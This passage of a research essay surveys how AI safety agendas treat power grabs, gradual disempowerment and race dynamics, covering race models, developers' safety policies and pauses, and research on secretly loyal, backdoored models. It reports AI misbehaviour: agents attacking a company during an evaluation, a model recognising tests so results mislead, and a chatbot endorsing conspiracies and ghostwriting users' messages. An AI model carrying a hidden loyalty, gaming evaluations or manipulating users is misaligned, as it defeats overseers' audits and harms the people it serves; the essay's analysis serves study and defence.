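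| Exclusive access to advanced AI | Corporate power, in the 2024 survey | Sharing dangerous abilities among several trusted parties |
| Institutions that no longer need people | Economic roles people could keep, in ARCHES | Human leverage over the state and culture |

Secret loyalties have the clearest counterpart in existing technical research, because a secret loyalty resembles a backdoor planted by an insider. Researchers who study backdoors could therefore work on secret loyalties without changing fields, although they would have to test whether their methods work there.

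They would also need cooperation from the company, which a chief executive under suspicion may not want to give. The work on access and verifiable audits in the 2024 list by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues is therefore as relevant as the work on detection.

Audits do not help against open loyalty. The closest technical work on it is the research on shared control in ARCHES, but the 2021 and 2024 lists did not include a problem about preventing coups based on that research.

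None of the 2016, 2021 or 2024 lists contains a problem about keeping institutions dependent on people. The human-compatible equilibria in ARCHES come closest, but they concern work and trade. Kulveit and colleagues ask how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, and when the loss of influence becomes critical. These are research problems by the standard used for the older lists, because their paper suggests measurements to start with.

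The measurements are still crude. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation to gauge whether people can understand it, but voters may control a government even if few of them could explain its tax code. Empowerment, the measure in the 2016 list, is more precise, but researchers would have to make it reflect how much an outcome matters before applying it to citizens.

A good measure could reveal a loss of influence without stopping it. To prevent that loss, a country could, for example, require its tax inspectors to be human, which would preserve their ability to refuse an unlawful order. But its tax office would be slower and more expensive than its neighbours', and each later government would be tempted to automate it. Kulveit and colleagues think such rules will work only if countries adopt them together.

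## Competitive pressure: from a reason for safety research to a research problem

Competitive pressure is the only one of the three structural risks named in both the 2021 list and the 2024 survey. In the 2021 list, Hendrycks and colleagues cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, but they took the pressure as given and looked for ways to make precautions cheaper. Studying the pressure itself means asking how strong it is, what it depends on and what would reduce it.

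Researchers could have started on these questions before the first problem list appeared. The technical report *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented a mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. A journal version followed in 2016.

### A race in five rules

The model has the following rules:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
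2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e.

The variable e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The variable µ measures how much capability matters. If µ is small, a team can gain more by dropping precautions than by being more capable.

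Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the two outcomes differ by e. The team also loses something. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

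s = µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise

The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

In an example with µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams start at full safety. If either team lowers its safety by 0.01, it gains 0.01 from winning more often and loses 0.005 from the added risk, so both teams have a reason to cut safety. They stop at a safety level of s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another 0.01 cut are both 0.005. At that level, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

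Both teams end up worse off. By the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that restates the model, each team's expected payoff here is 0.25, but it would have been 0.5 if both had kept full safety. Either team would therefore agree to keep full safety if it could trust the other to do the same.

### Enmity, information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

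| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. For two teams that know nothing, halving it removes the danger completely, because neither gains by cutting precautions.

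Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s and a lead of Δ, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is worth doing only if s is greater than Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity between the teams, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e and stays ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

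Extra teams usually add danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. For example, at µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

The model can also test the remedy in the 2021 list. Suppose researchers find methods that halve how much precautions slow a team down, which is equivalent to doubling µ. For two hostile teams that know nothing about capability, the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero. If they know each other's capability, it falls only from 67 to 42 per cent. The methods help in both cases, but a close race remains dangerous when teams know each other's capability.

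Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging teams. A merger lowers the risk in their model, but it also puts powerful AI in fewer hands, a harm the model cannot represent. If the winner uses a working AI to take over a country, that counts as a success. The model represents the other teams' fear of this only as enmity. This omission matters because Forethought advised against merging the leading AI projects partly to avoid concentrating power.

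### Races with more than one round

The 2013 model also assumes that the race happens once, that all teams feel the same enmity, and that everyone knows how much risk each level of safety carries. Armstrong and colleagues suggested letting the race unfold over time, enmity differ between teams, and information be uncertain.

*To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into rounds in which each developer chooses between SAFE, which costs extra and advances at speed 1, and UNSAFE, which advances faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends this model to populations in which developers compete with some rivals and not others. Two competing developers share the market in proportion to their speed. If the unsafe one moves twice as fast, it takes two-thirds of the revenue, while the safe one takes a third and pays for its precautions. Repeated rounds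 also let developers respond to a rival's earlier choices, for example by choosing SAFE only if the rival did.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants reacted to their opponent's previous choice and to their own position. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which fits the version of the 2013 model in which weaker teams take more risks. However, the participants were playing a simplified game, while a company has lawyers, customers and a reputation to consider.

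Later work complicates the 2013 model's finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because firms that compete over many rounds can use the information to notice that a rival has broken an understanding, while teams in a single race can use it only to judge how much safety to give up. Armstrong and colleagues had already warned in 2013 that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

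Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms may race forever if the shared risk is low, but not if it is high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma overstates the benefits of winning, understates the dangers, and ignores the chance that racing will provoke an opponent who might otherwise have held back. If that is right, better evidence about the risks could slow a developer down even without a treaty.

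*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive to go fast into impatience for the benefits, disregard for harm to others, and the wish to beat a rival. Separating them is useful because the remedies differ. An agreement between rivals could remove the wish to beat each other, but leave the industry impatient and still ignoring harm to everyone else.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

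In 2026, Anthropic gave competition as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

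Anthropic called this a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In a post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also said that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

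Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This applies only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

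Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the 2013 model. Much as in the model, the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. Anthropic could still choose to delay in a close race, but its policy doesn't require it to. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

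Anthropic's decision is better evidence of what a developer expects competition to do than of what competition had already done. The company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and that it had introduced its existing safeguards at reasonable cost. It also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, which suggests that competition can sometimes spread precautions. A company that weakens a promise also has an interest in citing its rivals as the reason.

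The change also affects protection against power grabs. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that companies prevent insiders, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on use. Such controls would make it harder to plant a secret loyalty. This is one of the recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to meet on its own, although it plans to keep records of all critical development work and check them for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

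### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, AI workers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the effort and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, so the letter did not require any company to give up its competitive position.

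In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was beginning to speed up the development of its own successors. He also cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. He thought this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with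 authoritarian ones.

Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, supported the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse by customers, but companies would still race to develop those capabilities internally, and the gap between what insiders and everyone else can use could widen.

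Governments were less receptive. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". He also quoted the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given the newspaper some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he argued a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, and that he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. In terms of the race model, he wanted to reduce competition among American companies while keeping a lead over a rival state, and the restrictions might increase that state's enmity.

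### Developers that accepted delay

Developers sometimes slowed down in 2026 despite competition from rivals. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most advanced models to work on safety. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they cited it as an example of how hard such a decision is when a developer doesn't know whether others apply comparable standards.

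Anthropic followed on 30 November. It delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described these as precautions, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, so it was accountable to new investors when it accepted the delay and the pause.

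These cases are evidence against the claim that no developer can risk waiting. They are weaker evidence against the race model, which usually predicts too little safety rather than none. OpenAI's pauses followed serious incidents, when continuing would also have harmed the company. Alberto thought OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of other developers, and a developer with a large lead can be more cautious. Nobody can observe how long either company would have waited without competitors.

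Anthropic's waiting periods suggest that a company may accept a much longer delay when its rivals must accept it too. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained AI system to research future models. In the legislation Amodei outlined on the same day, the wait could be 60 to 90 days, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The gap could have other causes, such as Anthropic wanting to try a short wait first.

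Amodei also argued that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few did so, he wrote, other companies became much more interested in those practices. This could work for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice. It is less reliable when caution means giving up months of progress, and Amodei also asked for laws.

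### Verification and shared measures

Verification is the part of the race problem best suited to technical research. Developers can make their caution conditional on a rival's only if they can find out what the rival is doing, and Anthropic's promises already depend on such evidence. Embedded evaluators are one solution, but thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not giving evaluators the full access promised, in order to protect their intellectual property. Researchers could therefore look for ways to prove that a company followed a safety rule without revealing how it trained its model. They could start with the work on verifiable audits collected by Reuel and colleagues.

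Developers also need a common way to measure progress. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed safety standards that would apply as models crossed capability thresholds, beginning with whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that one measure would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both before comparing results.

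OpenAI decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. The race models give conflicting results on whether this is wise. Publication could help developers keep an agreement, but without one, it could show a company that it is falling behind and tempt the company to cut precautions. Researchers could study which effect is stronger, and whether a company can prove that it is below a threshold without disclosing its exact position.

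Work on cheaper safety methods would help whether or not developers have an agreement to slow down. Evaluators who find a violation of an agreement still need someone with the power to stop it, and a company that never signed can ignore the terms. Governments would have to decide whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down, which developers the rules cover, and what happens to those that break them. The US and China would need an agreement of their own. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which verification research could not bring about without legislation.

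Giving governments legal authority over the AI race could also concentrate power. Amodei proposed that governments be able to block models they consider unsafe. A government with that power could stop private developers while exempting its own military projects, so the evaluators would need access to those projects as well.

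## 2025 and 2026: whether newer research lists include these risks

The 2016, 2021 and 2024 lists appeared before the detailed accounts of gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is dated 8 May 2025, so its contributors could have read both accounts. More than 100 people, including academics, government officials and staff of leading AI companies, had discussed a draft in Singapore on 26 April. A second edition followed in July 2026, and comparing the two editions shows what was added to one general list in 14 months.

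Song and colleagues drew on the first International AI Safety Report and on earlier lists, including the 2021 list, the survey by Anwar and colleagues and the list by Reuel and colleagues. They also used research plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Three research areas and a rule about policy

The 2025 edition has three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it works as specified. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves.

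Song and colleagues limited themselves to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and excluded research on AI policy. They added that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. In practice, they still included a good deal of social science. They wanted field studies of AI's effects on labour, inequality and market concentration, and suggested that developers learn from voting how to settle disagreements about a system's behaviour. So the rule alone would not have excluded a study of human leverage.

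Even so, the passages on power contain little detail. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues gave corporate power its own heading and research questions. Song and colleagues, whose sources include that work, mention only "market concentration", as one item in a list of topics for field studies.

Their section on loss of control comes closest to gradual disempowerment. It defines loss of control to include "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems that fight their overseers. The rest of the section covers what AI systems can do to escape control, such as hacking or evading oversight, and how often they try. It includes no research questions about why institutions hand over control.

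The section on societal resilience is a single paragraph. It calls for stronger economic, biological and information security infrastructure, and for research on how institutions and norms can adapt when AI systems act as autonomous entities. It doesn't address whether people will keep their influence over those institutions.

Song and colleagues did not discuss coups, but some of their technical proposals would help against one. They asked how developers can ensure that autonomous systems learn to follow the law. An army of such systems might refuse a president's unlawful order to clear protesters from a square, unless the president could change the law or choose how the systems interpreted it. They also recommended research on corrigibility, which means that an authorised user can change a system's goals or shut it down. Corrigibility would help a president carry out a coup if he were the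 authorised user.

Competition between companies and countries shapes the 2025 edition, although it is not one of the edition's subjects. Song and colleagues looked for "areas of mutual interest", where rivals can share research without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. They argued that no organisation or country benefits from AI incidents or from helping malicious actors. This is plausible for accidents but less so for power concentration, because a successful coup benefits the people who carry it out, and a government may gain when it no longer has to bargain with its citizens.

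Timing explains part of the omission. Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* in the same month as the Singapore meeting, which left little time to use it, but *Gradual Disempowerment* had been out for about three months. The reference list includes neither paper, but it includes ARCHES, which had discussed lost trade leverage five years earlier.

### The 2026 edition

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still excluded policy research but made societal resilience a fourth area. They argued that the growing number of incidents, including cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes, showed that prevention alone was not enough.

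Gradual disempowerment now appears in two places. The section on loss of control cites Kulveit and colleagues and adds a path to loss of control in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It recommends research on how this would happen and discussion of how people can keep meaningful control over institutions.

In a section on institutions for AI agents, Bengio and colleagues go further and treat the danger as a design problem. They suggest adapting market mechanisms to AI participants, creating systems for reputation, mediation and contracts between agents, and setting up institutions that give guidance on acceptable AI behaviour. They doubt that existing institutions will adapt quickly enough to use these designs.

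This is a research problem with directions to pursue, which the older general lists lacked, but most of the directions concern how AI agents treat one another and whether they follow rules. The proposals would make the agents more trustworthy without giving the government any new reason to need its citizens. For example, a tax office could run on agents with excellent reputations and still collect revenue for a president who had cancelled an election.

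Treating the danger as loss of control also leaves out cases where one person gains the influence that others lose. In the 2026 wording, AI systems gain that influence, but in the example of the obedient army they gain none, because the president holds all of it.

Bengio and colleagues discuss power more directly in a passage on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They write that these models distribute power, and that some models might concentrate a great deal of it if kept closed. Open models are also easier to misuse because users can remove the safeguards, and the research problems that follow all concern misuse. For example, one team removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. This made the model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added after the main training did. Methods that try to erase knowledge from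 a finished model withstood only several hundred steps of further training. Better methods could make it safer to release powerful models openly, and so indirectly spread power.

The passage on AI use inside companies is also relevant to power grabs, though Bengio and colleagues wrote it with other dangers in mind. Developers use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight. The 2026 edition proposes secure infrastructure that would let external authorities learn about internal uses that cross regulatory thresholds. An authority with such access might notice a chief executive using a model more capable than any outside the company, which Forethought considered one of the main routes to a coup.

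Bengio and colleagues also want to measure the automation of AI research to see whether safety work keeps pace with new capabilities. For example, they would track capital's share of research spending and how the work is divided between people and AI. The same figures would show how much an AI company still needs its researchers, and so how much leverage those researchers have when they object to something.

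The 2026 edition improves on the 2021 list in its treatment of competition. Bengio and colleagues write that market incentives failed to prevent some incidents that researchers had known for years how to avoid. They call for research on better incentives and on how companies' internal processes lead to missing safeguards. They also recommend hardware that would let a company or state prove, without revealing its secrets, that it is keeping an agreement. Both proposals are ways to change the conditions under which companies or states compete, whereas the research in the 2021 list was mostly meant to make precautions cheaper.

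The main report does not discuss coups or power grabs. A guide near the front sorts the priorities into seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control, but power concentration is not one of them. The guide lists the sections to consult for each area but leaves out the section on institutions for AI agents, so a funder who relied on it could miss gradual disempowerment.

### Calls for research on power

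Some funders and small research groups have made power their main subject. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, defined the danger as AI enabling a small group to gain durable control over everyone else's lives. Longview expected typical grants to start at $100,000 to $2 million a year and last six to 18 months. A second track offered money to individuals wanting to move into the field.

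Longview Philanthropy's *New RFP on extreme power concentration* names twelve priority areas. Machine learning researchers could most easily apply under secret loyalties, AI that follows the law, or AI tools that inform and empower citizens. Lawyers, economists and security specialists would be better placed to work on frontier companies' policies, government use of AI, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the political economy of a changed world. The remaining areas are foundational research, monitoring the situation, building computing capacity in democracies, and bringing people into the field.

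This is much broader than anything in the general lists. Reuel and colleagues excluded government uses of AI in 2024, whereas Longview made oversight of those uses, including in national security, one of its priorities. But applicants to a funding call have to design the work themselves. A student interested in human leverage would probably apply under political economy, and would still have to turn that subject into a question she could answer in 18 months.

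Other funders have supported more specific projects. Future of Life Institute's *Mitigate AI driven power concentration* describes one grant for an index of how AI contributes to power concentration under different kinds of government, including mature democracies. Under another, the Center for AI Safety will invite research on tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models, on the argument that open models could spread access to AI more widely if their safeguards were harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues recommend the same technical work to limit misuse, so a researcher could do it without knowing its connection to power concentration.

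Forethought invited people to get in touch through its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, open until 1 February 2026, even if they had no concrete idea or did not seem to have the right expertise. It offered money, calls with experts, visits to its Oxford offices and help with setting up projects.

### Secret loyalties as a technical problem

Work on secret loyalties has gone furthest in turning a risk into research tasks. Kwon and colleagues set out a research agenda in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for ICML 2026. They argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with a loyalty that a developer openly declares. A secret loyalty is designed to escape all three, so finding it requires technical methods.

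Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places such loyalties along two dimensions, according to its summary. The earlier example of the founder who sells his model to ministries can illustrate them.

The first dimension is how widely the loyalty is active. The founder could train the model to obey him only when it reads a particular phrase, or to check continuously for chances to help him. The second dimension is how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. It might always do one thing, such as lock ministers out of their systems, or it might work out what would help the founder most.

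A conventional backdoor has a fixed trigger and a fixed action. The agenda therefore extends existing backdoor research to models that use judgement.

Each kind of loyalty is hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose an auditor tests the founder's model on 3,000 random situations. If the loyalty is active in one situation in a thousand, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of testing at least one such situation. If it is active in one in a million, the chance is 0.3 per cent. A broader loyalty would show up more often, but the model might also recognise the test and behave well. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research tested a version of Claude, the model so often remarked that it was being tested that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of alignment.

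Kwon and colleagues think defenders have one advantage, because a secretly loyal model favours a particular person or group. An auditor could, for example, give a model pairs of requests that differ only in who would benefit, and compare the answers.

They report that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models in ways that escape black-box audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. This is good evidence that the danger is technically possible on a small scale. They also mention a deployed model that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence, because looking up someone's opinions is very different from helping him take over a country.

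Two of the agenda's five directions are clear enough to start on immediately. One is to build "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to study it safely. The other is to test how well existing defences work on them. A research team could train a model to favour an invented politician, give it to auditors who don't know which politician it favours, and count how often they identify him.

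Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), presented as a rough note, covers how an attacker could install a secret loyalty by tampering with training data, which is one of several possible methods. Formation Research, a group concerned with power concentration, centers its experimental agenda on model organisms and ways to detect, verify and remove secret loyalties. It says very few people work on the problem.

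Newcomers can also work on secret loyalties through a project stream that Lamerton and Kwon offer at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. They write that other researchers have already built and audited models with narrow loyalties. Their goals include developing good auditing methods and getting the relevant people to use them.

The table compares the tasks that these lists offer technical researchers.

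| Task | Proposed by | How well specified |
|---|---|---|
| Build models with secret loyalties and test defences on them | Kwon and colleagues; Formation Research | Well: the flaw is known, so success is easy to score |
| Keep poisoned data from installing a loyalty | Forethought | Fairly well: the attack is defined, but the note is preliminary |
| Make AI systems follow the law | Longview Philanthropy; Song and colleagues | Partly: someone must decide whose reading of the law counts |
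| Measure AI's effect on power concentration | A Future of Life Institute grant | Partly: the team must first decide what to measure |
| Design institutions that prevent gradual disempowerment | Bengio and colleagues | Loosely: few proposals address why institutions need people |

The tasks closest to existing machine learning research are the best specified. They deal with hidden control of an AI system rather than open loyalty.

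### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Researchers have also begun to look for disempowerment in how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and another, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They studied "situational disempowerment", which a person experiences to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her to put economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

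Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations. They rated conversations for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or did afterwards. They also recorded conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a vulnerable user.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in a sample of this size. About one conversation in 300, or roughly 5,000, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in conversations about subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health.

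In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and told them when to send them. Sharma and colleagues also found some evidence of actual harm. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others sent messages it had drafted and regretted it, often saying "it wasn't me."

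Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. This coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers did not attribute the rise to them. Different kinds of users may have started to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

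Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation, and developers use human ratings to train models. In a separate test with invented prompts, a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer, although its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones. Competition for satisfied users could therefore encourage disempowering behaviour, but Sharma and colleagues note that some people may want to defer to someone else.

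The sample covers one company's consumer product, so the rates may differ for other chatbots and for workplaces.

### What single conversations can't measure

The study's definition does not consider how much a person can influence the world. Sharma and colleagues write that people can be empowered within almost any situation, and they give a prisoner with limited freedom as one example of the situations people face. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is not situationally disempowered, though he can change very little. Similarly, citizens who understood that their government no longer needed them would do well by this measure even after losing all their leverage.

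The reverse can also happen. A president who believes a flattering chatbot is situationally disempowered, and he still commands the army.

Adding up individual results would not solve this, because leverage depends on how many people an institution needs. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 clerks and needs at least 600 to function. If 401 of them refuse an unlawful order, the ministry stops. If the ministry had automated most of the work and needed only 50 clerks, stopping it would take 951 refusals, even with all 1,000 still on the payroll. Every clerk may have had accurate and helpful conversations with a chatbot, so an analysis of those conversations would find nothing wrong.

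Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they themselves measured. They link the two by suggesting that, before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people who work alone. If the teams win and their output does not reflect the values of their human members, important work may drift away from what people want.

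The link is plausible, but testing it would require data on which teams win and whose values their work reflects. Individual effects could also weaken people's explicit influence. If a chatbot misleads many voters, they may vote against their own interests. To measure a society's loss of influence, researchers would need evidence about institutions, such as how many people a ministry needs and whether citizens' objections still change its decisions.

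### A narrower gap and separate lists

The table applies the three levels of treatment to both editions of the Singapore Consensus and to the specialist agendas and calls.

| Risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Specialist agendas and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled power grab | Not mentioned; legal alignment and backdoor detection are relevant | Not mentioned; outside oversight of AI use within companies is relevant | Research problem, best developed for secret loyalties |
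| Loss of human leverage | Not mentioned; the nearest phrase is "passively ceding control" | Research problem, though most proposals concern the conduct of AI agents | Priority area, under political economy |
| Competitive pressure | Mentioned, as a limit on what rivals will share | Research problem, through verification and company incentives | Not the main subject |

The gap has narrowed for gradual disempowerment. Within 14 months, the Singapore Consensus went from mentioning it in a phrase to including it as a research problem. Calling it a research problem is generous, because it takes up only part of one section and the proposed solutions only partly fit it. Competitive pressure has also become a research topic, while power grabs have mostly moved into specialist lists. Two editions of one document can't show what every general list contains, but the Singapore Consensus draws on many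 of them and has contributors from most of the leading developers.

Separate lists let specialists define a danger precisely without persuading 100 people from 13 countries to agree on it, and they let funders pay for work that a consensus document would leave out. A student who already worries about coups now has an agenda, a mentoring programme and several possible funders.

A student who starts from the Singapore Consensus is less likely to find these risks. She might work on backdoors or safeguards for open models and never learn that the same methods could help prevent a coup.

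## Why the lists left structural risk out: the explanations tested

General problem lists were slow to turn structural risks into research problems. They did so for competitive pressure in 2024 and for the loss of human leverage in 2026, and they still do not discuss power grabs directly. Each of the six plausible explanations implies which lists should contain which risks, so the lists can provide evidence for or against it. However, there are only about ten lists, and several explanations may be true at once.

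### Definitions that fix on malfunction

A power grab carried out with a working AI system is not a malfunction. If the lists left structural risks out because of how their authors define safety, authors who define it as the absence of malfunction should omit these risks, and authors with a broader definition should include them.

The 2016 list, which covers only accidents, fits this prediction. Later lists fit it less well. The 2021 list went beyond accidents but still added only a discussion of competition, while the 2024 survey covered malicious use even though its own definition of safety excluded it. Authors evidently set a definition aside when they want to cover something it excludes. A narrow definition may also reflect a choice authors made for other reasons, since the 2016 authors knew they were leaving out economics and policy.

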